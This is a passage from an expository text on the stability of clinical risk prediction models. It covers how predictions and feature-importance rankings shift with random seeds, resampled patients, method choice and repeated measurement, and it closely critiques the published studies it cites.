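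### The same model from 40,830 patients and from 500

Riley and colleagues applied the bootstrap to GUSTO-I, an early-1990s trial of heart attack treatments. Of the 40,830 patients in the dataset, 2,851 (7%) died within 30 days. They used eight variables, such as age and blood pressure, to predict death with a logistic regression. The regression had a lasso penalty, which shrinks the variables' weights and can drop some variables. They then did the same with a random sample of 500 of these patients.

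| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| c-statistic | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Range across retrained models for an original risk of 0.2 | About 0.15 to 0.25 | About 0 to 0.8 |
| Average MAPE | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| Largest MAPE for any patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |

On the c-statistic alone, the model built from 500 patients looks slightly better. Its c-statistic also varied little between bootstrap models, with 95% of the values between 0.77 and 0.82. The c-statistic is an average over all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. With 35 deaths and 465 survivors, there are 16,275 pairs, and each survivor is in only 35 of them. Moving one survivor's predicted risk from the lowest in the dataset to the highest would therefore change the c-statistic by about 0.002.

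The average MAPE of 0.023 is large relative to these patients' risk, since most had a low risk and 0.023 is a third of the overall death rate. Differences between models could also change decisions. If doctors acted at a risk of 0.1, some patients with an original prediction of 0.2 had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below that threshold in another model.

Lasso programs usually set the penalty size by cross-validation with random folds, so a little of this spread may come from the seed, but the bootstrap alone can't show how much.

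### The seed's share of the spread

Miller and Blume ran both arms. In a simulation with five variables, three of which affected the outcome, they knew every patient's true risk. They trained each kind of model 100 times per arm, with 500 or 5,000 training patients, and predicted the risks of the same 10,000 other patients each time. For the second arm they could draw new training patients from the simulated population, so they didn't need the bootstrap. These are the 95% interval widths for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5:

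| Model | 500 patients, resampled | 500 patients, seed only | 5,000 patients, resampled | 5,000 patients, seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression with polynomial terms | 0.407 | 0 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
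| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

With 500 training patients, the two-layer network's predictions for such a patient typically spanned 49 percentage points. The models' average accuracy in that arm was nearly the same, between 72.4% and 73.8%. The logistic regression with polynomial terms gave identical results with every seed, but its predictions still moved by 41 points when the patients changed.

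To work out the seed's share, the widths have to be squared, because independent sources of variation add up as variances. If the predictions are spread in roughly the same shape in both arms, the ratio of the squared widths is the ratio of the variances. For the two-layer network, that gives

(0.137/0.491)² = 0.08 with 500 patients

(0.093/0.154)² = 0.36 with 5,000 patients

So the seed's variance was about 8% of the resampled variance in the small training sets and 36% in the larger ones.

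The figures of 8% and 36% are the seed's shares of the total variance only if the resampled runs also changed the seed. Miller and Blume do not state whether they did. If so, the resampled variance already includes the seed's part. If every resampled run used the same seed, the seed's variance has to be added to the total, and the shares fall to about 7% and 27%.

The two simple logistic regressions have almost the same optimal solution, but with 5,000 resampled patients, the one trained on random batches had a width of 0.114 and the deterministic one 0.081. The extra width probably comes from the random batches, so the resampled arm seems to include at least some of the randomness of training. This could happen even with a single seed, because the same seed puts different patients in each batch when the dataset changes. The higher pair of shares is therefore probably closer to the truth.

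Miller and Blume conclude that the seed alone can cause variation "comparable" to that from resampling the entire training set. The figures for the two-layer network don't support this with 500 patients, where the seed-only width was 28% of the resampled width. With 5,000 patients it was 60%, and calling that "comparable" is generous but arguable. The word fits best for the logistic regression trained on random batches (0.105 against 0.114), but a deterministic solver would remove the seed's effect from that model completely.

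With ten times as many patients, the network's resampled width fell by 69%, but its seed-only width fell by only 32%. The seed therefore matters more, relative to sampling, with a large dataset than with a small one. The seed-only width was measured on a single fixed training set at each size, and another set might have given a somewhat different seed effect.

Treatment decisions followed a similar pattern. The threshold in the simulation was about 0.53. For the same group of patients, the two-layer network's flip rate with resampled data fell from 0.40 to 0.16 as the training set grew. When only the seed changed, the flip rate was 0.06 with the smaller training set and 0.07 with the larger one. Miller and Blume repeated the experiment in GUSTO-I, where the networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients. The threshold there was about 0.07, so a patient whose predicted risk moved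 between 0.3 and 0.5, for example, would stay above it.

A team that wants a clean answer can train several seeds on each resample. The total variance of a patient's prediction then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between training samples + average variance between seeds within a sample

Suppose a team draws 50 bootstrap samples and trains four models on each, using a different seed for each model, for 200 models in all. For one patient, predictions from models trained on the same sample have a standard deviation of 0.04, and the 50 average predictions, one per sample, have a standard deviation of 0.10. Seed variance adds 0.04²/4 = 0.0004 to the variance of those averages, so the variance between training samples is 0.0100 − 0.0004 = 0.0096. The seed variance for a single model is 0.04² = 0.0016, or 14% of the total variance of 0.0112.

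### Changing the method on the same patients

Predictions also depend on the kind of model. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, used five methods to predict deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, from the same six variables in the same 6,087 patients. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.84. A neural network, ridge regression (a penalised form of logistic regression) and plain logistic regression all had 0.84.

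Different models could give the same patient very different risks. For one patient, logistic regression gave 36%, the network 37% and a random forest 3%. All three are above the 2% threshold for suspecting a clot, so the decision would have been the same. For another patient, the decision would have depended on the model, because logistic regression (1.1%), the network (1.2%) and the random forest (0%) were below the threshold, while ridge regression (2.8%) and a support vector machine (10%) were above it.

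Part of this disagreement comes from poor calibration, which was clear for the random forest and the support vector machine and which a team could try to correct. The researchers also seem to have fitted each final model only once, so the differences include any effect of the seed on the forest and the network. The individual predictions are better evidence than the paper's error rates at the 2% threshold. According to those rates, 5% of the patients the network cleared had a clot, which is too high for a well-calibrated network that clears only people with a risk below 2%.

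The minimum sample for this problem was 266 patients by a standard calculation. The team had more than 20 times that many, but the methods still disagreed.

### Seeds in medical imaging

Deep networks for medical scans take a lot of computing to train, so researchers often train one and report its score. In *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), Bosma, Peeters and colleagues retrained published algorithms seven to ten times on unchanged data. The best and worst runs differed in AUC by 0.023 for detecting prostate cancer on MRI, 0.038 for detecting pancreatic cancer on CT, and 0.017 for judging whether lung nodules were malignant. Each run was already an average of five to 20 networks.

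Such gaps are large enough to make one method look better than another by luck. Bosma and colleagues compared runs of the same method using the paired bootstrap, which scores both runs on the same redrawn test patients. Because the method was the same, only about 5% of the comparisons should have been significant at the usual level, but 26 of 174 (15%) were. The 15% is rough because the 174 comparisons came from only 24 trained algorithms.

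The paired bootstrap tests whether one trained model beats another on patients like these, but it can't be used to tell whether one way of training beats another because it ignores how the scores would change with retraining. To compare training methods, Bosma and colleagues recommend training several models with each method, then shuffling the scores between the two methods to see how often chance produces as large a gap. In their simulations, this test gave a false positive 4.7% of the time. They also estimated that if every team in a prostate imaging competition retrained its algorithm, the current winner would have a 38% chance of coming first again.

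These experiments cover only the first arm, since the training patients never changed. Bosma and colleagues describe the variation from retraining as significant compared with "data variance", by which they mean variation from the choice of test patients. They report scores but not each patient's predictions. One run of the prostate or pancreas algorithm took about 180 hours on a graphics processor, so training 200 bootstrap models for the second arm would take about 36,000 hours, or about four years on a single processor.

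### Whether it matters once a model is frozen

Bosma and colleagues accept that only the finished model's performance matters for clinical use, not the stability of its training. Riley and colleagues also see cases where instability does little harm. If doctors act at a risk of 5% to 10%, it hardly matters that a patient's prediction could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Prescribing statins to everyone with a predicted heart disease risk above 10% may reduce disease in the population even if some individual predictions are unreliable.

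These are good reasons not to reject a model just because some predictions are unstable. But if equally reasonable models predict risks from 0 to 0.8 for the same patient, most of them must be far from that patient's true risk, and there is no reason to think the frozen model is an exception. Testing the frozen model on new patients can show whether about 20 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome, but not whether 20% was right for any one of them. The spread across retrained models is therefore most useful for deciding which predictions a doctor should not rely on, especially when the doctor will use the number itself to guide a conversation with the patient.

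### More patients

A larger training set is the most direct remedy for training-sample instability. For the deterministic logistic regression in Miller and Blume's simulation, the width fell from 0.260 with 500 patients to 0.081 with 5,000, a reduction by a factor of almost exactly the square root of ten. Halving the width therefore takes four times as many patients. Reducing it to 0.05, or about 2.5 points either way, would take about 5,000 × (0.081/0.05)², or 13,000 patients, for this simple model with five variables and a common outcome.

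The usual minimum sample sizes are much smaller because they are set to meet less demanding criteria. One criterion is to estimate the overall risk to within 0.05, which takes (1.96/0.05)² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 385 patients, when that risk is 0.5. Another is to limit overfitting, where the model learns chance patterns in its training data. Riley and Collins used 752 GUSTO-I patients with 53 deaths, which met these criteria for seven variables. Across bootstrap models, predictions for a patient with an original predicted risk of 0.4 still had a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.6. Predictions were less stable for women (average MAPE 0.027) than for men (0.017).

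Newer sample size calculations try to account for chance differences between samples. The calibration slope is ideally 1, and lower values mean that predictions are too extreme. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) gives an example in which 300 patients are enough for an expected slope of 0.9, but the slope varies widely between samples of that size. The paper proposes choosing a size that gives an 80% chance of acceptable performance. This requires substantially more patients than targeting the expected slope when there are fewer than about ten variables, and a similar number when there are 10 to 30. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) introduces pmsims, a software package that estimates the required size by simulation.

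Even a very large sample doesn't settle which method to use, as in the thrombosis study, and the effect of the seed shrinks only slowly as the sample grows. A larger sample also can't remove chance in the outcome itself.

### Simpler models

With 500 patients, logistic regression, which is deterministic, had about half the width of the two-layer network and was slightly more accurate. Miller and Blume suggest choosing the more stable of two models that perform equally well, as do Riley and colleagues. The simulation favored logistic regression, though, because the outcomes were generated from a logistic model. Where the true relationship is more complicated, a simple model may be consistently wrong for the same patients, and neither arm would reveal the error.

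Restricting a flexible model can also make its predictions more stable. Riley and Collins built random forests from the 752 GUSTO-I patients. With the software's default settings, which let the trees grow without limit, the average MAPE was 0.047. Limiting the trees to three levels lowered it to 0.019, the same as for the lasso. Part of the difference may arise because larger trees fit the individual patients in each bootstrap sample more closely. Setting aside 300 of the 752 patients to correct the forest's calibration raised the average MAPE back to 0.045, mainly because it left fewer patients for training.

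### Averaging over seeds and bagging

Averaging the predictions of k models trained with different seeds divides the variance due to the seed by k, but doesn't reduce the variance due to which patients were in the training set. Vos and colleagues' proposal to train with many seeds works this way. If the resampled runs in Miller and Blume's simulation also changed the seed, averaging over unlimited seeds would narrow the two-layer network's width from 0.491 to about 0.47 with 500 patients, and from 0.154 to about 0.12 with 5,000.

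Bagging trains each model on a different random resample of the patients and averages the results. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability*, proved that with enough models, this makes any method with predictions between 0 and 1 stable across seeds. Their concern was that an analyst who dislikes a result can change the seed and run the analysis again. They call a method stable if two runs with different seeds have at most a probability δ of giving predictions that differ by ε or more. Each model, or "bag", uses a fixed fraction of the patients, drawn without replacement. For k patients, the number of bags V must be at least

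V ≥ [ln(2k/δ)/ε²] × (4v² + 2ε/3)

where v² is the variance of a single bag's prediction. The team may not know v², but for predictions between 0 and 1 it can't exceed 1/4. For one patient and at most a 10% chance of a difference of 0.1 or more, the formula gives (ln 20/0.01) × (1 + 0.067), or 320 bags. Giving the same guarantee for 1,000 patients at once takes 1,057 bags. Reducing the tolerated difference to 0.01 for one patient takes about 30,000.

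These are worst-case numbers, and fewer bags would often be enough. Williams and Schuler tested 320 bags on a small neural network, using one simulated dataset of 100 patients and 1,000 seeds. Predictions for the same test patient differed by more than 0.1 in 75% of pairs of runs without bagging and in none with it.

The guarantee applies to one fixed dataset. If the 100 patients include nobody like the person being diagnosed, none of the 320 bags will either. Training on 100 other patients could give a quite different answer that is just as stable across seeds. Bagging can somewhat reduce a flexible model's sensitivity to individual training patients, but it can't supply patients missing from the dataset. A random forest is a form of bagging, and Riley and Collins's default forest was much less stable than the lasso.

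### Training a network to agree with its bootstrap models

In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) tried to get the benefit of averaging from a single network. They trained 200 networks on bootstrap samples, then trained a final network on the original data with a penalty for predictions that differed from theirs. On GUSTO-I, the average distance between the network's predictions and the median of the bootstrap networks fell from 0.059 to 0.019, with little change in AUC. An ordinary average of the 200 networks was even closer to the median, but it is harder to explain because the networks relied on the variables in different ways.

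The improvement is hard to interpret because the penalty rewards closeness to the bootstrap networks, which is also what the score measures. If the ordinary network were of the same kind as the bootstrap networks, about 5% of its predictions should be in the outer 5% of theirs. The figure was 6% in simulated data but 87% in GUSTO-I. The bootstrap networks in GUSTO-I must have differed systematically from the ordinary one, so some of the gain may come from correcting that mismatch. GUSTO-I is large enough to test the improvement more directly, by training the penalised network on several separate groups of 5,000 patients and comparing the risks it gives to the same people.

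## Checking whether the important features stay the same

Researchers often publish a ranking of the variables, or features, that a model relied on most, and others use these rankings to decide which biomarkers to study next. The ranking can change even when the model's accuracy stays the same, because different combinations of features can support equally good predictions. To check a ranking, researchers retrain the model with new random seeds, new data splits or new patients and see which features stay near the top.

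### How to score a feature

A random forest has a built-in importance score for each feature, calculated from the splits in its trees. Each split divides a group of patients in two, and the algorithm picks the split that leaves the two new groups least mixed between ill and healthy. The usual measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people with the disease. A group of 48 people, 14 of them ill, has an impurity of 0.413. Suppose a memory test splits them into one group of 16, with 12 ill, and another of 32, with 2 ill. The average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to 0.203, so this split adds 0.210 to the memory test's score in that tree. The test's score for the whole forest is the average of its scores over all the trees.

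Permutation importance uses the model's performance instead. Researchers shuffle one column of the test data, so that each patient gets someone else's value, and record how much the performance drops. If the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.80 when they shuffle the white blood cell counts, the importance of that count is 0.05. Random forest programs often do this with "out-of-bag" patients, those left out of a given tree's random resample.

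Shapley values, which researchers usually calculate with a method called SHAP, divide up one patient's prediction. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10% and the model gives a patient 20%. From systolic blood pressure alone it would predict 18%, and from diastolic pressure alone 17%. Systolic pressure therefore adds 8 points if it comes first and 3 points if it comes second (20 − 17), and its Shapley value is the average, 5.5. Diastolic pressure adds 7 or 2 points, for an average of 4.5. The two values add up to the 10 points that needed explaining. With M features, the average covers every possible order:

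φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)!/M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction from those features alone. To rank features for a group of patients, researchers average each feature's absolute Shapley values over all of them.

These scores measure different things, so they can rank the same model's features differently. Vos and colleagues scored the features of one breast cancer forest using SHAP, a similar tool called LIME, and the forest's built-in method, and the results differed widely. By contrast, *Using random forests to model 90-day hometime in people with stroke* ranked 15 features in 75,475 patients by an accuracy-based score and by impurity, and the two rankings shared four of their top five features. Frailty and stroke severity were the top two in both. They scored far above the other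 features, which makes a ranking easier to repeat.

### Why correlated features trade places

Systolic and diastolic pressure carry much of the same information, so once a tree has split the patients by one, the other adds little. Chance can affect which one the tree uses first, because the seed determines which features are available at each split, and the sampled patients determine which of those looks slightly better. In the Shapley example, if retraining swapped the 17% and the 18%, the two pressures would switch order of importance while the patient's predicted risk stayed at 20%.

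Correlation between features can make permutation scores too low or too high. If researchers shuffle systolic pressure, the model can still use diastolic pressure, so both may get low scores even if blood pressure matters a lot. Shuffling also creates impossible patients, such as someone whose systolic pressure is below their diastolic pressure, and the model's errors on them can push the scores up. Wallace, Mentch and colleagues (2023), in *Use and misuse of random forest variable importance metrics in medicine*, warn that out-of-bag scores are biased towards correlated features and that medical researchers still rely on them. One remedy is to shuffle the two pressures as a pair, which gives a single score for blood pressure.

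Ranks also exaggerate small differences. If two features score 0.101 and 0.099 and each score varies by about 0.005 between runs, their order is close to random. Readers can see this only if a paper reports the scores and their spread, not just a top-ten list.

Changing only the random seed can change the importance scores. Heumos and colleagues trained a liver cancer classifier on gene activity ten times without fixing the seeds, and the weights of its ten most important genes varied considerably. Fixing the seeds made the weights constant, but this only repeats one of many possible results. *Local MDI+* (2025), which introduces a new way to score features for each case, trained five forests with different seeds and counted the different features that appeared across the five top lists for each case. With ten features per list, the count would be 10 if all five forests agreed and 50 if their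 lists had nothing in common. The new method had the lowest counts, which is a good sign, although a method that always favoured the same features would also do well.

### Voting over 400 seeds

Vos and colleagues designed a method to remove the seed's influence on the ranking:

1. Leave one person out of the data.
2. Set the seed to that person's number plus the number of the run.
3. Train a random forest on everyone else and predict the diagnosis of the person left out.
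4. If the prediction is correct, record the forest's most important features. If it is wrong, record nothing.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 400 times.
6. Rank the recorded sets of features by how often they occurred, which gives that person's ranking.
7. Do the same for everyone else, then vote again across all the personal rankings to get one for the group.

Vos and colleagues used the forest's built-in scores because SHAP and LIME took longer and also changed with the seed. They tried between 50 and 1,000 runs and found that the rankings were stable by 400 runs.

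For 48 people, this means up to 19,200 forests. They use only 447 different seeds, because runs for different people can have the same seed, such as the second run for person 1 and the first run for person 2. The overlap probably matters little, and the paper suggests a way of combining the person and run numbers that would mostly avoid it.

### What they found in patients' data

In the first experiment, researchers reran code that predicts schizophrenia remission in five drug trials. They reran only the random forests, with every random seed changed to 42. Overall balanced accuracy went from 0.737 to 0.735, but results changed substantially in two subsets, one of chronic patients and one of older adults. These figures come from testing the models on the same patients they were trained on. When the code held out one whole trial at a time for testing, balanced accuracy was 0.539, compared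 with 0.537 originally, and the subset results differed less.

In both the original study and the rerun, the models looked useful on the patients they were trained on but were little better than guessing on patients from a new trial. That was the original study's main point, so Vos and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that the rerun fell short on three kinds of reproducibility, including whether a new analysis leads to the same finding.

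In a breast cancer dataset with 683 records, cell size was the top-ranked feature with both seeds, 42 and 43, when 80% of the data was used for training and 20% for testing, but the next four places differed between the seeds. With tenfold cross-validation or leaving out one person at a time, bare nuclei came first. The paper's own method gave a stable group ranking within 256 runs.

In the diabetes dataset, the two seeds gave the same feature ranking with the 80/20 split, but accuracy changed from 91.4% to 97.1%. Those figures fit 64 and 68 correct predictions out of 70, a difference of four records. Tenfold cross-validation gave a markedly different ranking, which also changed with the seed. The new method settled within 400 runs, and the ranking for one person differed from the group's.

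These data may not come from diabetes patients. Vos and colleagues list 351 records with 35 columns, but the dataset they cite has 768 people and eight measurements, according to mlbench's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*. Their numbers match the ionosphere dataset, which has 351 records and 34 features (35 columns with the outcome) in a list of standard datasets at Caltech. That dataset contains radar signals collected in Labrador, according to mlbench's *Johns Hopkins University Ionosphere database*. The match in size doesn't prove a mix-up, but if there was one, "subject 1" is a radar signal, and the result is evidence about random forests and not about patients.

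The last dataset had 23 features from 48 people, 14 of them with Alzheimer's disease. The top five features from the 80/20 split and the top five from tenfold cross-validation shared only one, a score called FAST. The new method's top five included FAST, memory, apathy and attention. Vos and colleagues take this as support for the method, because all four had differed between patients and healthy people (p < 0.001) in an earlier analysis. But that analysis, *Discrimination between Alzheimer’s Disease and Late Onset Bipolar Disorder Using Multivariate Analysis* (Besga, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015), came from the same research project as the 48 people's data, so the agreement is not an independent check. The 2015 paper had 26 healthy people and 37 with Alzheimer's, and Vos and colleagues do not explain why their group sizes differ.

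FAST would probably rank first under almost any method. It grades how far a person's everyday functioning has declined, from no difficulties to being unable to hold up their head, and the clinician leading the study scored it. It is therefore close to a restatement of the diagnosis. In the 2015 analysis, a random forest separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 95% accuracy using clinical observations such as FAST, and 60% using only blood markers.

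### What more seeds can and can't settle

The method deals well with variation caused by the random seed. Changing the seed once takes one extra run. If the third most important feature then drops out of the top five, the researcher knows not to build a theory on it. Voting over hundreds of runs should give a ranking that another team can repeat from the same data, whatever seeds they choose. Vos and colleagues also published their code.

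Growing one larger forest is a simpler way to get much of this benefit. A forest's built-in score is an average over its trees, so averaging the scores of 400 forests with 500 trees each is equivalent to growing one forest with 200,000 trees. *optRF*, a preprint about choosing the number of trees, found that larger forests gave more stable results, though the gain was not proportional to the number of trees.

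The reported running times are puzzling. On the breast cancer data, the method took 7.2 minutes, while leaving out each person once took 15. A method that repeats the leave-one-out test 400 times can't be faster than running it once with the same forests. At that test's speed, 7.2 minutes is enough for about 330 forests, but 400 runs for each of 683 people would need 273,200 forests. The full procedure probably takes much longer than the paper reports, though it is still practical for small datasets.

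New seeds also add no patients. In the Alzheimer's data, the method classified all 48 people correctly. The exact 95% interval for 48 out of 48 starts at the accuracy L for which a perfect score would have a 2.5% chance:

L⁴⁸ = 0.025, so L = 0.926

The true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 93% to 100%, however many seeds the team runs. Treating the 19,200 predictions as independent would raise the lower limit to 99.98%, but this is the same mistake as counting recordings instead of patients. Based on the 14 people with Alzheimer's, the model's true detection rate for the disease could be as low as 77%.

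The ranking is uncertain for the same reason. With 48 people, an observed correlation of 0.6 between a feature and the diagnosis has a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.76. Two features with observed correlations of 0.5 and 0.7 could easily be in the opposite order in the population. But with enough seeds, the vote would nearly always rank them the same way, because every forest trains on the same people. If memory scores were unusually low in these 14 patients by chance, all 400 runs would reflect that. Besga, Chyzhyk and colleagues (2020), in *An Imaging and Blood Biomarkers Open Dataset on Alzheimer's Disease*, call the small sample the major limitation of these data.

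Recording features only after a correct prediction creates another problem, because it uses the diagnosis of the person left out. If the forests classify someone correctly in 100 of the 400 runs, that person's ranking comes from those 100, although most forests got the diagnosis wrong. Someone whom every forest misclassifies gets no ranking, even though this is the kind of error a doctor would most want to understand. The rule may have removed little in the Alzheimer's data, where accuracy was 100%. In the breast cancer data, accuracy was 99.5% with the new method and 97% with ordinary leave-one-out testing. New seeds alone are unlikely to remove five sixths of the errors. Favouring correct runs may have contributed, but the paper doesn't explain how the runs were combined into one accuracy.

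Every run uses the same measurements, so repeated runs can't capture changes in a feature's importance over time, contrary to another claim by Vos and colleagues. To see how people's values change, researchers would have to measure them again.

### Ranking features on redrawn patients

To find out whether a ranking depends on who was in the study, researchers have to change the patients. The main options differ in what they can expose:

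| Check | What changes | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Many seeds | Random choices during training | A ranking that depends on the seed |
| Bootstrap | Patients redrawn from the same study | A ranking that depends on a few patients |
| Stability selection | Random halves of the same study | Features that a method selects only in some samples |
| Independent cohort | Patients, and often sites and equipment | Features that matter in only one study |

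For a bootstrap ranking, the steps are similar to those for individual predictions:

1. Draw as many patients as the study has, at random with replacement.
2. Rebuild the whole model, with a new seed.
3. Score the features on the patients who were not drawn.
4. Repeat at least 200 times.
5. For each feature, report the middle 95% of its ranks and how often it was in the top five.

A feature whose rank varies from 1 to 3 is a much better candidate for further research than one whose rank varies from 1 to 20, even if both ranked first in the original model. If two correlated features keep replacing each other, it makes sense to score them as a group.

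Matijevic and Yau looked at SHAP rankings of only six features in bootstrap networks that predicted heart disease in 4,434 people from the Framingham Heart Study. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the top two features in one network and at the bottom in some others. A researcher who used just one of these networks could therefore have reported blood pressure as the most important predictor or one of the least important. The networks may also have had different seeds, so differences in the patients sampled were not necessarily the only reason the rankings changed.

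Cross-validation is an easier but weaker check. *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025) used it to rank predictors in breast cancer. In each of five folds, the team trained a model and shuffled each feature five times in the held-out patients, which gave 25 scores per feature. They called a feature stable if the 2.5th percentile of its scores was above zero and at least 80% of the scores were positive. The first condition requires nearly all 25 scores to be positive, so the second adds nothing. Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their patients, so the scores vary less than they would in separate studies. A feature can pass this test and still change rank, because the test only measures whether the feature helped.

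Stability selection, which a software manual on R-universe credits to Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), asks how often a method selects a feature at all. Researchers draw a random half of the patients, run a method that keeps some features and drops the rest, such as the lasso, and repeat this many times. They then keep the features selected in at least a share π of the halves, often between 60% and 90%. If the method selects q of N features on average, the expected number of irrelevant features among those kept is at most

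q²/[(2π − 1)N]

If stability selection picks 20 of 1,000 proteins in each random half of the patients and keeps those picked in at least 90% of the halves, it should keep at most 400/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.5, irrelevant proteins on average. This limit assumes that the method does better than guessing and is equally likely to select any irrelevant protein. The second assumption often fails in medical data, where some irrelevant proteins are correlated with relevant ones. Correlation can also make stability selection miss a relevant feature. If the lasso picks systolic pressure in half the samples and diastolic pressure in the other half, neither reaches the 90% threshold, even though every model includes a measure of blood pressure.

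### Whether the features hold up in another cohort

A feature can be stable within one group of patients and fail to replicate in another. *Characterization of Parkinson's disease using blood-based biomarkers* ranked blood proteins by stability in one cohort, then tested the top ten in a second cohort of 215 Parkinson's patients and 102 people without the disease. Four of the ten again differed between patients and controls, in the same direction as before. If none of the ten were related to the disease, we would expect a test at the usual 5% level to find about 0.25 of them differing in the same direction, so four is good evidence that some are related. The other six may have been false leads, or real differences too weak to detect in a group this size. The second analysis couldn't adjust for the dose of Parkinson's drugs, so medication could explain part of the agreement between the cohorts.

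Agreement can be much higher. *Transcriptional pathobiology and multi-omics predictors for Parkinson's disease* found 874 genes with different activity in patients' blood. In other cohorts, 502 of them differed again at the 5% level, compared with about 44 expected by chance, and 491 of those changed in the same direction. This analysis tested each gene separately, whereas a random forest can leave out a gene because it selected a correlated one. But many of the genes were related to neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. A single change in these cells could shift many genes together, so the 491 genes represent far fewer than 491 independent findings.

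Other biomarkers have not replicated. In *Neither Replication nor Simulation Supports a Role for the Axon Guidance Pathway* (2008), Li, Rowland and colleagues tested a published panel of 23 genetic variants for Parkinson's risk on two new sample sets, with 525 patients and 518 controls in total. One variant was significant in one of the sets (p = 0.03). With 23 variants and two sets, chance alone would produce about two significant results. The combined model showed a mild association.

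*Exploring the reproducibility of functional connectivity alterations in Parkinson's disease* compared brain scans from three datasets, all processed the same way, and found no differences between patients and healthy people that were consistent across any two datasets. Many random subsamples of a single dataset also disagreed, even though the scanning conditions were identical. The paper attributes this to differences between patients, but small subsamples would also disagree by chance, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart without more patients.

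### Why a patient's ranking is not a list of causes

In Vos and colleagues' method, a patient's ranking comes from the built-in scores of forests trained on everyone else. The patient's own measurements only determine which runs count, so the ranking is not a list of reasons why that person is ill, although it looks like one. With 48 people, any two training sets of 47 share 46 people, so it is not surprising that all 48 personal rankings matched the group's.

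In their preprint, Vos and colleagues suggest that personal rankings could show which biomarkers to collect from each patient and so avoid unnecessary tests. But the method can only rank biomarkers after the patient has had the tests, because it needs the patient's measurements to make a prediction and the diagnosis to check it.

Shapley values use the patient's own measurements, but they explain the prediction, not the disease. A high FAST score may account for most of a person's predicted risk of Alzheimer's, but the score measures losses such as the ability to dress or wash, which are consequences of dementia. A feature can also be important because it is correlated with a cause that nobody measured, or because the scoring method favours it. In *Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana*, a forest ranked knowledge of contraception second in importance, but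 logistic regression found no clear link with use (p = 0.64). The paper suggests that the relationship was too complex for the regression to detect. Another possible reason is that impurity scores favour features with many possible values, and the knowledge score probably had more than features such as marital status.

That paper warns against reading its forest scores as evidence of cause, and Vos and colleagues give a similar warning about theirs. A model can predict well from a symptom, a cause or a side effect of treatment, and its ranking does not distinguish between them. To learn whether changing a biomarker would help patients, researchers have to change it and measure the effect, preferably in a randomised trial.

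## Measuring the same patient twice

Once a hospital has frozen its model, the prediction f(D, s, x) can change only when the patient's measurements, x, change. The measurements may change because the laboratory or scanner is imprecise, or because the patient's body has changed slightly since the day before. To separate these two causes, researchers have to measure the same people again.

Much of the recent evidence comes from epigenetic clocks, models that usually estimate a person's biological age from a blood sample. They use DNA methylation, small chemical tags on DNA whose pattern shifts with age. A laboratory chip measures how often each of several hundred thousand sites carries a tag, and a typical clock is a weighted sum of a few hundred of these values. Some clocks are designed to predict actual age, others the risk of death or the current pace of ageing. Companies sell them to people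 who want to know whether a new diet or habit is working, so it matters how much the result would change without one.

### How to run the study

1. Freeze the model and all the processing that turns raw data into its inputs.
2. Recruit people like those the model is meant for.
3. Split one blood sample in two and take both halves through the whole laboratory procedure, or scan the person twice in one session. The differences are mostly assay or scanner noise.
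4. Take new samples from the same people after hours, days or weeks, at an interval like the one between real tests. Record the time, recent meals, illness and medication.
5. Measure each new sample in duplicate. Otherwise assay noise stays mixed in with the biological change.
6. To test the effect of one event, such as a meal, also sample the same people at the same hours on a day without it.

Zhai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of water intake on routine laboratory test parameters in healthy adults*, ran 30 routine blood tests on 38 fasting students. They drew blood from each student five times in two hours and ran every sample twice in a single batch. Counts of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, varied within a student by 8.7%, and the analyser added 3.9%. For haemoglobin, the analyser contributed more variation (4.1%) than the student did (1.0%).

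### Four ways to express the result

Suppose a clock's estimates for people of the same age have a standard deviation of 4 years. Each person's estimate also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the laboratory adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 year. The variances are 16, 4 and 1.

The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from differences between people. For new samples taken on different days, it is 16/(16 + 4 + 1), or 0.76. If the laboratory reruns the same tube, both runs reflect the same day, so only laboratory noise lowers the ICC, which is then 20/21, or 0.95. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

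The standard error of measurement (SEM) gives the noise in the units of the result. It is the square root of the within-person variance. With two measurements per person, researchers can calculate it from the differences:

SEM = (standard deviation of the differences)/√2

The minimal detectable change (MDC) is the smallest difference between two measurements that noise alone would rarely produce. Both measurements contain noise, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 × SEM. In people who haven't changed, 95% of differences are smaller than

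MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

| Measure | Same tube, run twice | New samples on different days |
|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SEM | 1.0 year | 2.2 years |
| MDC | 2.8 years | 6.2 years |

If this clock's estimate of a patient's age drops by 4 years after a month of exercise, the change is too big to be laboratory noise but well within ordinary day-to-day variation.

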